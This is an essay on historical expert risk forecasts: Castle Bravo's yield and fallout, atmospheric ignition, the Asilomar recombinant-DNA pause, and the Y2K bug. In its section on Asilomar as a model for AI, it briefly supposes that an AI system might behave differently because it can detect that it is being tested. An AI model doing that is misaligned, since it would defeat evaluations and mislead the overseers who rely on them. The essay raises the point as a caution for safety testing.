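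The number is therefore a journalist's report of what one man remembered fourteen years after the test, and it can't be used to judge whether the physicists were well calibrated. Taken literally, either version would also be far too precise. Like "no chance whatever", it leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, which Ord and colleagues describe.

Dudley had asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory published a new analysis and found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons, more than a million times the yield of Castle Bravo, could ignite the oceans only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

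### How large would Bravo be?

Bravo yielded 15 megatons, more than forecast, though accounts differ on the exact forecast. Los Alamos National Laboratory puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at roughly 5 to 6, while a range of 4 to 8 is also cited.

To see how bad a miss this was, suppose the designers had meant 4 to 8 as a 90% range. Errors in yield are naturally thought of as multiples, so we can put the range on a logarithmic scale and assume a bell curve:

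middle of the range = √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 megatons

standard deviation = ln(8 / 5.66) / 1.645 ≈ 0.21

distance of the outcome from the middle = ln(15 / 5.66) / 0.21 ≈ 4.6 standard deviations

A result at least that far above the middle has a chance of about one in 500,000, so on this reading the forecast was far too precise.

Besides this range, the designers had an upper limit for safety planning. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), quotes a message that Los Alamos sent to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February 1954, eleven days before the explosion. The message gave a most probable yield and an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to plan for more than 15 megatons. The rule throughout the series was to protect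 people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. Bravo heavily damaged the buildings on Bikini Atoll, but the explosion itself killed nobody.

How bad the forecast looks depends on which statement we score. If we read 15 megatons as a limit with a 1% chance of being exceeded, the outcome was a one-in-a-hundred event. The designers were still too confident in their best guess, and the rest of the series is better evidence of this than Bravo alone. The actual yields below come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

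| Test | Forecast in February 1954 (megatons) | Forecast revised after Bravo | Actual yield | Actual ÷ February forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | about 2 |
| Yankee | 8 (for a device later withdrawn) | 9.5 | 13.5 | not comparable |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

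A range of 4 to 8 megatons allows for an error of a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Of the five tests with a comparable February forecast, only Nectar fell within that margin. The less well-known Romeo test missed its forecast by a slightly larger factor than Bravo. Koon's yield was a ninth of its forecast, below the range of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons that its designers at Livermore had allowed for.

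Five tests are a small sample, and the errors were probably related, since several of the devices came from the same laboratory and relied on similar calculations. The revised forecasts were better, though they came out on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon, and so can be judged only on the last three tests. Union and Nectar fell within their new ranges, and Yankee exceeded its forecast by about 40%. The designers had quick and unambiguous feedback, and they seem to have learned from it within weeks.

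### The isotope that was supposed to be inert

The standard explanation for Bravo's yield is that the designers assumed lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, would be inert. *Castle Bravo at 60*, by the historian Wellerstein (2014), and internal Los Alamos documents both give this explanation. It appeals to people interested in expert error because a single unexamined assumption would explain the entire surprise.

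The claim that ignorance about lithium-7 caused the surprise also appears to be false. Physicists in 1954 did know very little about how lithium-7 behaves, and the Los Alamos estimate for the relevant reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos calculations show lithium-7 adding little to Bravo's yield. Surprised, they asked the Livermore laboratory for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results.

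Bates and Chadwick suspect a fault elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders cannot repeat their work because weapons codes are secret, but two laboratories with separate codes agree, and neither gains much by replacing a known mistake with an unknown one. Bravo was probably still what Ord and colleagues call a model failure, but nobody can now identify which part of the model failed.

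### Where would the fallout go?

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout forecast for Bravo failed for reasons separate from the error in predicting its yield, and that the inhabited islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. Many accounts instead blame the unexpected yield for the fallout disaster. Brookings, for example, attributes the contamination to the designers' miscalculation.

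The planners' main precedent was the Mike test of 1952, a 10.4-megaton explosion on another atoll in the Marshall Islands. Afterwards, monitors could account for only about 5% of its radioactive debris. One explanation was that the rest had risen into the stratosphere and stayed there long enough to lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Commander Pate, the task force's weather officer, was so convinced of this explanation that he proposed relaxing the rule that the wind must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands.

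His superiors refused, because nobody had proved that the stratosphere would trap the debris. They made their forecast more cautious in three ways. They counted fallout for twelve hours after the explosion instead of the six suggested by experience, included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of the 100 used in earlier studies, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. The change in particle size alone doubled the area they treated as dangerous.

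The planners applied all these allowances to a cloud of the wrong shape. They assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere. They expected debris from higher up to take more than twelve hours to fall, by which time it would be too dispersed and weak to do much harm. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across and was full of pulverised coral. Some of the grains that reached Rongelap Atoll were half a millimetre wide, large enough to fall quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach Rongelap's northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours.

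Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that widening the forecast danger zone by 40 miles, roughly the extra radius of the real cloud, would have put both Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik inside it. To show that the yield was not to blame, they compare Bravo with Union, whose 7-megaton yield was close to what had been expected of Bravo. They describe the two clouds as not greatly different, which is a bit generous, since after ten minutes Union's was 45 miles wide and Bravo's was 75. But 45 miles is still three times the width the planners had assumed, and every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap.

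Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind, and Wellerstein repeats this explanation. The task force's weather officers objected to it at the time. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with the officers, finding that the forecast winds differed from the actual winds by no more than the normal margin of error.

The planners could have learned more from Mike. Wellerstein points out that before Bravo, the Americans generally didn't map fallout downwind of their tests in the Marshall Islands. Most of Mike's fallout went north over open sea, and they measured only the small part that went south. Hardly anyone had looked where the debris was most likely to be, so the missing 95% was weak evidence that the stratosphere had trapped it. A critic named Plank told the task force in July 1953 that fallout might come from the top of Mike's cloud, but the planners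 regarded the possibility as mostly academic.

According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the fallout overexposed about 665 people living on the islands. It also reached 28 American servicemen on Rongerik and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September, and it is still disputed whether the radiation or his treatment killed him. In *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), Wellerstein writes that the Commission also greatly underestimated how long the islands would stay contaminated. He attributes the error partly to honest ignorance and partly to a wish to look in control.

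### A bound and a best guess

Ruling out ignition was easier than forecasting Bravo's yield. Konopinski and his colleagues only needed to know that nitrogen would burn too slowly to keep the reaction going. They could be wrong about the reaction rate by a large factor and still reach the right conclusion, and their pessimistic assumptions made it likely that any error would overstate the danger. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield itself, so an error in either direction would make their forecast wrong.

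This doesn't explain why the fallout forecast failed, since it also had generous safety margins. The planners added margins to the quantities they already knew to be uncertain, such as particle size, but not to the width of the source or the height from which dangerous debris could fall. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less likely to make this kind of error, because any way of burning the air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. They could still have made it, which is why they mentioned the possibility of some other kind of burning.

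Stars also provided independent evidence about ignition. They contain the same elements as air and water, at far higher temperatures, and Bethe noted that these elements would burn up quickly in stars if they reacted easily. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars were known only from theory. For the fallout forecast, the independent evidence would have come from the Mike test, but most of it had not been collected.

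It also mattered who could find a mistake. During the war only a few physicists with security clearance could check the ignition argument, and Compton, who according to Buck approved the test, apparently never saw the calculations. But the argument used ordinary nuclear physics, and by March 1946 Bethe could publish a version of it in a magazine. That month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the coming underwater test. Bridgman said he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought any argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider.

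Nobody outside the weapons laboratories could check the forecast of Bravo's yield, and seventy years later outsiders still can't check the explanation for why it failed. The fallout forecast drew some criticism from inside the programme, but the people living on Rongelap, who had the most reason to question it, had no say in it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Before the atomic bomb existed, physicists argued over whether anyone could release atomic energy at all. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, supposedly by the next day. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he oversaw the first one.

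Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on artificial general intelligence, use these stories to argue that confident expert statements about what technology cannot do deserve little trust. Some readers who largely share their conclusion have objected that the cases are unclear and hand-picked, and both objections have some merit.

Ord notes that Rutherford may have deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared what people might do with it, and that Szilard's idea may not have come the very next day. The timing was also not a coincidence, because Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. This makes the forecast a less striking example of bad luck, but it still gives little reason to trust forecasts, since Rutherford could not have foreseen that his speech would help to refute him.

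When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, Fermi said 10%. The chain reaction of 1942 is only weak evidence against that estimate. It favours an estimate of 50% over Fermi's by 5 to 1, but it also favours Fermi's over an estimate of 1% by 10 to 1. The failure was mostly in communication, because few people who hear "remote" will think of one chance in ten. Still, if the information needed to settle the question was missing in 1939, that supports Ord and Yudkowsky's broader point that such things are hard to foresee.

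Hand-picking the examples is a bigger problem. Suppose history contains a thousand confident expert dismissals of new technologies. There would be ten blunders if experts were wrong in 1% of them, and 500 if they were wrong in half. Anyone looking for three or four examples would find them either way, so we learn almost nothing from finding them about which rate is correct. Ord's and Yudkowsky's examples overlap with each other and with those of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also uses the Fermi example. The overlap could mean that clear cases are scarce, or only that these writers read one another.

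Even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for how often experts are seriously wrong. If there have been only about a hundred technologies as important as nuclear power, and experts badly misjudged two of them, the rate of serious error is at least 2%. That rate is low, but far too high to justify calling something "impossible". Ord and Yudkowsky often claim only that experts can be wrong even when they confidently dismiss something, and a single good example is enough to show that.

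Their examples do not show that experts usually err by underrating technology, and Bethe described the opposite error in his interview with Horgan. He recalled that in 1942 he and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but that they later found it very difficult to ignite.

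## Recombinant DNA: a hazard that did not appear

In 1974, some biologists feared that using recombinant DNA to move genes between species might make a harmless bacterium dangerous. Unlike the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, they could not calculate whether this would happen, and the most direct way to find out was to do the experiments that worried them. They paused some of the work, wrote strict rules for the rest, and loosened those rules over several years as the danger failed to appear.

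### The experiment that Berg postponed

Until the early 1970s, biologists could move genes between organisms only in the few ways that occur in nature. Then they learned to use restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular places. One of these, isolated in 1972, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, outlines the method he published with Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in 1973. They cut DNA into fragments, linked a fragment to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) and put the result into bacteria. When the bacteria multiplied, they copied the added gene too.

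The first serious objection came before this method existed. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning, with a more laborious technique, to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan that June at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack. Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population, and he telephoned Berg to object. He also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* with a colleague but never sent it, according to Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

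Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. There was some reason for concern, because SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. But the virus had also contaminated early polio vaccines, and when about 100 scientists reviewed the risks of tumour viruses in January 1973, the available data on several million vaccinated people showed no change in cancer rates. The scientists still thought a fuller study was needed.

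### The letter, the pause and the meeting

Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973. The method was so easy that many more laboratories would soon be able to combine almost any DNA they liked, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published the Berg letter, asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The committee also asked for an international meeting and for a safety committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The moratorium had no legal force, but everyone seems to have observed it.

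About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a day-by-day account. The organisers spent the last night writing recommendations, which ended the general pause and matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment meant safer laboratories and equipment. Biological containment, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments.

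The NIH committee adopted these recommendations as interim rules the day after the meeting. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines that were binding on the researchers it funded, and it did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

### What the participants believed

Hardly anyone stated a probability. The best collection of what people said about the risk is *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could have said the risk was zero. David Baltimore, another organiser, recalled telling Berg much the same thing in 1971.

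Mertz said that even if the chance of danger were only one in 10³⁰, she did not want to be the person who created a monster that killed a million people. Taken literally, this would be 10⁻²⁴ expected deaths, which could not justify giving up a thesis project. She was evidently describing how she felt about responsibility, so her figure is no more useful for measuring calibration than Compton's odds.

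If these recollections are accurate, the people who called for the pause thought harm was unlikely and wanted to be careful anyway, so they were not overconfident. But most of these accounts were given later, and scientists disagreed widely at the time. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions on some of the work. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg in September 1974 that the public was in no danger, though laboratory workers might catch an infection. James Watson signed the Berg letter and then, at Asilomar, called for the moratorium to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. It was a fair question, because there was little new evidence.

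The final vote makes the meeting look more united than it was. The organisers had expected to lose and had hoped to avoid a vote, but only four or five people opposed the recommendations. Cohen, who voted against, later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. Others had practical reasons to agree. The night before, a law professor had explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if someone got hurt, and many participants expected the government to impose rules if they didn't write their own.

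Their judgments of risk also depended on whose experiment it was. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the danger in other people's work but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have found a way to stop worrying if he had needed the technique himself. Perhaps all the experiments were safe and everyone simply knew more about their own, but Grace points out that discussion should then have resolved the differences fairly quickly.

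The participants were experts in molecular biology, but many of the questions were about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group's report included calculations on such questions, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them.

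### Testing the fear

By 1977 scientists had largely accepted the point about K-12. Participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that year concluded that there was no serious risk of turning the strain into an epidemic pathogen. Animal viruses remained a concern because bacteria might deliver their DNA to parts of the body the viruses would not normally reach.

At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues tested this with polyoma, a virus that can give mice tumours. Mice catch polyoma easily, so even a small amount of successful transfer should show up. The group put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, both by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected, and the group published the results in 1979.

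The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) planned its own polyoma test in February 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the test took two years of complicated work and required approval from British regulators. The test measured how well the recombinant DNA infected mouse cells in culture. None of the molecules tested was as infective as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less so.

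EMBO hoped from the start that its experiments would help loosen the rules as well as identify real risks. That is a reason to look closely at the design, but it was fair in one important way, because the experiments could have embarrassed EMBO by producing a highly infective molecule.

A more serious limitation is that the tests covered only one virus and a few ways of carrying it. They could show that bacteria were a poor way to spread polyoma, but they provided little evidence about a toxin gene in a hardier strain, or about a combination nobody had thought of. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace quotes at length, concluded that the few risk experiments the NIH sponsored left some core questions about new hazards unresolved.

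The polyoma results also came too late to explain all of the change in opinion. EMBO's advisers recommended much looser rules in November 1977. In January 1978 they and the NIH held a workshop in Ascot, England, where virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. The NIH adopted most of the virologists' recommendations that December, and the revised rules put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted special precautions. EMBO's advisers did not cite their own polyoma results until February 1980. Scientists may have known some of the findings before publication, but they changed their minds largely because of arguments and existing knowledge about bacteria and viruses.

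Competition from abroad also created pressure to relax the American rules. In France, researchers did an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory when the American rules would have required the most secure kind. EMBO's representative told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. The rules were probably too strict by then, so this pressure did no obvious harm, but it would have been just as effective against rules that were still needed.

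### Was the pause a mistake?

In 1995 Berg and Singer concluded that the people who had seen no risk at all were right, but they still called the scientists' response prudent. In 2000 Berg said, "we overestimated the risks, but we had no data as a basis for deciding". Watson came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake and wrote in 1979 that he wouldn't spend a penny looking for diseases created by recombinant DNA. Baltimore remained proud of Asilomar and told Grace that the risk had turned out to be at the low end of what people had thought possible.

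The fear about ordinary recombinant DNA work was a false alarm. Precautions are unlikely to explain the good safety record of ordinary experiments, because most of them have gone unregulated for decades and high school students now do some of them. The weakened bacteria also gave less protection than people thought. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and his colleagues later found that some of these strains could survive by feeding on the contents of burst wild bacteria.

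The record is less reassuring about experiments that scientists avoided or did only under special conditions. Berg makes an exception for anyone wanting to clone "really nasty things". Church gives the example of researchers who added a gene to mousepox, expecting a milder virus, and got a more dangerous one.

It is harder to say whether the scientists should have known better in 1975. Their later statements are subject to hindsight bias, so the arguments people made at the time are better evidence. The best of these was Davis's argument that gut bacteria must already be picking up foreign DNA, and that any advantageous combinations would already be widespread. He was right, but his argument had the same weakness as the cosmic-ray argument for collider safety. It was reassuring only if the natural combinations resembled the laboratory ones, and in 1974 nobody had shown that genes commonly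 moved between distant species.

No one knew how bacteria would process animal genes, either. Berg and Singer explain that the genes of complex organisms are often interrupted by sequences that a cell must cut out of the RNA copy before making a protein. Bacteria generally can't do this, so they usually can't make a working protein from an unaltered animal gene. Biologists discovered this by using recombinant DNA, and it made one of the scenarios discussed at Asilomar much less likely.

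The case for caution also depends on how much it delayed research. The pause lasted only seven months, from the Berg letter to Asilomar, and covered a limited set of experiments. The strict rules lasted much longer. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, in the foreword to the memoir by Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. Watson also remembered a delay of a couple of years, but neither estimate comes from a systematic study.

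The precautions had other drawbacks. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time between 1976 and 1978. European governments paid for a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg that was obsolete soon after it was built. Some patients may have waited longer for useful drugs; one molecular biologist argued in 1977 that the technique could relieve a growing shortage of insulin. There seems to be no estimate of the delay's financial cost or of any deaths it caused.

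A made-up example shows how much depends on that missing number. Suppose the delay cost 1,000 lives, the feared accident would have killed a million people, and the precautions would have halved its probability, *p*. The precautions were worth it if:

0.5 × *p* × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or *p* > 0.2%

A scientist who thought the risk was "small" could have put it above or below 0.2%. Because the participants didn't state probabilities, we can't tell whether their own beliefs justified the rules they approved.

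Given what people knew in 1974, the short pause still looks reasonable. It did little harm and gave scientists time to consult people who knew more about infectious disease. The case for keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 is weaker, especially after Falmouth. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, which meant that proposals to relax the rules could look like attempts to break them. Fredrickson adds that the containment rules made it harder to find out what the risks were.

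Even so, several things made correction possible. Scientists could test a feared mechanism on a few mice in a secure laboratory, without exposing the public. They could keep doing the safer experiments under containment while they learned more. Because the rules were conditions of funding rather than laws, the NIH could change them without going to Congress, and by about 1982 little central oversight remained.

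### What the meeting left out

Baltimore said at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer say there was too little time, and that the human applications were too distant and speculative. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that scientists and the public had been arguing about the future of human genetics since the 1960s. Asilomar narrowed this argument to laboratory safety, but the older worries persisted and contributed to a bitter public controversy in West Germany in the 1980s.

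The participants spent almost all their time on accidents, which proved very unlikely, and deliberately set aside weapons. That omission looks worse in retrospect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA techniques. Baltimore thinks natural pathogens are still more promising as weapons, so the technique may not have added much to the danger.

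They also left out most of the people who would bear the risks. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, but participants at the meeting never formally discussed the letter. Commercial interests were already present. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that researchers in San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Compliance was therefore less complete than Grace's study suggests.

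### Asilomar as a model for AI

Grace examined whether Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI by comparing the two on six features that might make such efforts less likely to succeed.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | AI, as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | Less familiar kinds of harm |
| Concern among leading scientists | High, though divided | Lower, and rarely leading the effort |
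| Difficulty of assessing the risk | Speculative, across several disciplines | Similar |
| Usefulness of precautions if there was no danger | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Limited | Limited |
| Time until the feared harm | Immediate | Often fifteen years or more |

Two of these differences have since shrunk. Some eminent AI researchers now warn of catastrophe, and developers already have to consider whether current models could help attackers. Grace is also cautious about how much Asilomar achieved. The scientists showed they could pause a few experiments for a few months, but it is unclear whether they would have halted a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse.

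Histories published around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 give further reasons to be cautious about using it as a model. Yi recounts criticism that the meeting treated a social question as a technical one and excluded people whom the technology would affect. Cassata and de Chadarevian show how quickly international rivalry began to shape the rules. Both problems seem likely to be worse for AI, where companies do most of the leading work and no single funder has the power over them that the NIH had over biologists. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and competition is now more intense.

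For some AI risks, researchers may have no equivalent of the polyoma test. In that test, a bacterium that infected a mouse in a sealed laboratory would have shown on a small scale what people feared might happen outside. But a small or closely watched AI system may not behave like a more capable one that millions of people use, and it might behave differently because it can detect the test. When a contained test does reproduce the feared mechanism, as it may for some kinds of hacking, developers can set strict rules and relax them based on evidence, as the NIH eventually did. Reassuring results from tests that don't reproduce the mechanism would be a poor reason to relax the rules.

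## The Y2K bug: false alarm or successful repair

Programmers could confirm that the Y2K bug existed by setting a computer's clock forward, but people had to guess how many systems had the bug, how much damage it would do, and whether the damage would spread. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

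### The fault

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers stored only the last two digits of the year. Many went on doing this until the early 1990s, according to Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study. Computers calculate ages, interest and repayment periods by subtracting one date from another, and with two-digit years the subtraction fails when the interval crosses into 2000. For a 30-year mortgage granted in 1970:

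with four digits: 2000 − 1970 = 30 years

with two digits: 00 − 70 = −70 years

Lou Marcoccio of the consultancy Gartner told senators in October 1998 that banks had trouble with 30-year mortgages as early as 1970 (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Small Businesses to Global Corporations*, 1999).

Embedded chips, the small processors inside other machines, could make the same mistake. Brown and Campbell describe a pump that measures flow by subtracting one clock reading from another. If the pump was running at midnight, its chip might calculate that time had gone backwards, but if it was off, it might work normally because both of its next readings would come from the same century. So an engineer who found a two-digit clock still didn't know whether the machine would fail.

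No one knew how many such clocks there were, either. The New York Review of Books put the number of microchips in the world's equipment at about 50 billion. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says that 2–3% of embedded chips were projected to fail in late 1998 and early 1999, but that tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%. Out of 50 billion chips, the projections meant at least a billion failures and the tests meant 500,000. Marcoccio had already told the committee in October 1998 that about one in 100,000 would fail, the same rate the later tests suggested. Senators therefore had this estimate fifteen months before the deadline, but Marcoccio had also seen published figures of 10% and 20%, and they would have struggled to know whom to believe.

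Ordinary software was easier to inspect, but there was an enormous amount of it. The railway Union Pacific had 12 million lines of code in one programming language alone and expected the conversion to take 100 people a year. Testing accounted for up to half the cost of a typical repair, because changing a program can introduce new faults.

### The forecasts

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at an investment bank, was unusual in stating a probability. In spring 1998 he put the chance of a global recession at 60%, according to Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998). By July he had raised it to 70% and thought American output could fall by 5%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*. John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K effort, said the consensus among economists was a loss of 0.2% or 0.3% of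 output and no recession, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2000) reported that the American economy grew at annual rates of 4.8% and 5.3% in the first two quarters of 2000.

Successful repairs do not excuse Yardeni's mistaken forecast of a recession. He knew that repairs were under way but thought there was too little time to finish them. Koskinen, by contrast, said experts had told him in early 1998 that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did any more work. Work continued, so the quiet new year does not show that their forecast was wrong.

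Among engineers, the clearest forecast came from Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University. In July 1998 he gave his colleagues four probabilities, which Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, calls fairly typical of what engineers working on the problem then thought:

- 5% for serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours
- 15% for lesser but still significant disruption
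- 60% for indirect harm from business failures abroad
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

The last of these is roughly what happened. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, Anderson's forecast scores about 1.03. An uninformed forecast of 25% for each outcome would have scored 0.75.

Anderson then changed his mind on good evidence. The university's departments listed their systems and either tested them or asked the suppliers. By December 1999 he had concluded that none of the bugs they found would have seriously harmed the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January. He wrote this three weeks before the deadline, when events could still have proved him wrong. He was still too pessimistic about some other things, and expected major failures at industrial plants.

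Gartner made the most detailed predictions. Marcoccio told the senators that 15% of companies in the best-prepared countries, including the United States, would have at least one failure that threatened to interrupt business. The figure was 33% for countries such as France, 50% for Germany and Japan, and 66% for China and others. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that if the predictions were correct and nobody acted, Y2K could deal the world economy a "devastating blow".

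These numbers were less alarming than they sounded. Marcoccio expected the failures to be spread over three or four years, and only 10% of them to last three days or more. In April 1999 Gartner predicted that just 10% of all Y2K problems would appear in the first two weeks of January, according to Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999). Nobody counted the failures afterwards, so we can't score the predictions. The closest thing to a check is an entry in the Senate committee's final report, which lists malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses but not their severity.

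By late 1999, governments were mostly right about their own countries. Brown and Campbell expected no more than a "transient effect" on American growth. Officials did worse when judging other countries. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some places, and a semi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

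### What it cost and what broke

There was no agreed way to count Y2K spending, partly because companies often replaced old equipment and repaired the date fault at the same time. Most of the estimates below appear in the Senate committee's final report.

| Source of estimate | Covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.3 billion |
| US Commerce Department | United States | about $100 billion |
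| IDC, a market research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |

Brown and Campbell were confident that the American total would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. Their central figure of $100 billion comes to about $365 per person.

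The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems after the date change, but found that staff had corrected most of them quickly and that none had caused serious disruption. Some merchants who hadn't installed a free software update charged customers' credit cards twice. An American military satellite system failed at its ground station. In health care, a fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. A tissue processor at a veterans' hospital would not run automatically, but staff could still operate it by hand. Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden had trouble with dialysis machines, and a device for measuring bone density at a Japanese university miscalculated patients' ages, apparently because of the same kind of subtraction as in the mortgage example.

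This list probably leaves out many failures, because companies had no reason to report a problem they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee also finished its work on 29 February 2000, before slow-developing errors in medical or financial records had much time to surface. But it couldn't confirm that Y2K caused every failure on the list, and computers also fail in other years. Some of the failures came from the repairs. A phone company in Milwaukee had to reprint part of its directory because its new Y2K-compliant software had filled the government listings with errors.

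### Those who did little

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and organisations that spent little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body met for the first time in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Schools and small businesses that had ignored the problem reopened in January 2000 with few difficulties. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed.

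The Senate committee called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and experience from the United States, and they did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites. Many organisations kept extra staff on duty, switched to manual operation, or turned their clocks back. The journalist Chris Barton reported a further explanation from Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission. Logan said that countries that spent little on Y2K, such as Russia and Vietnam, depended less on technology.

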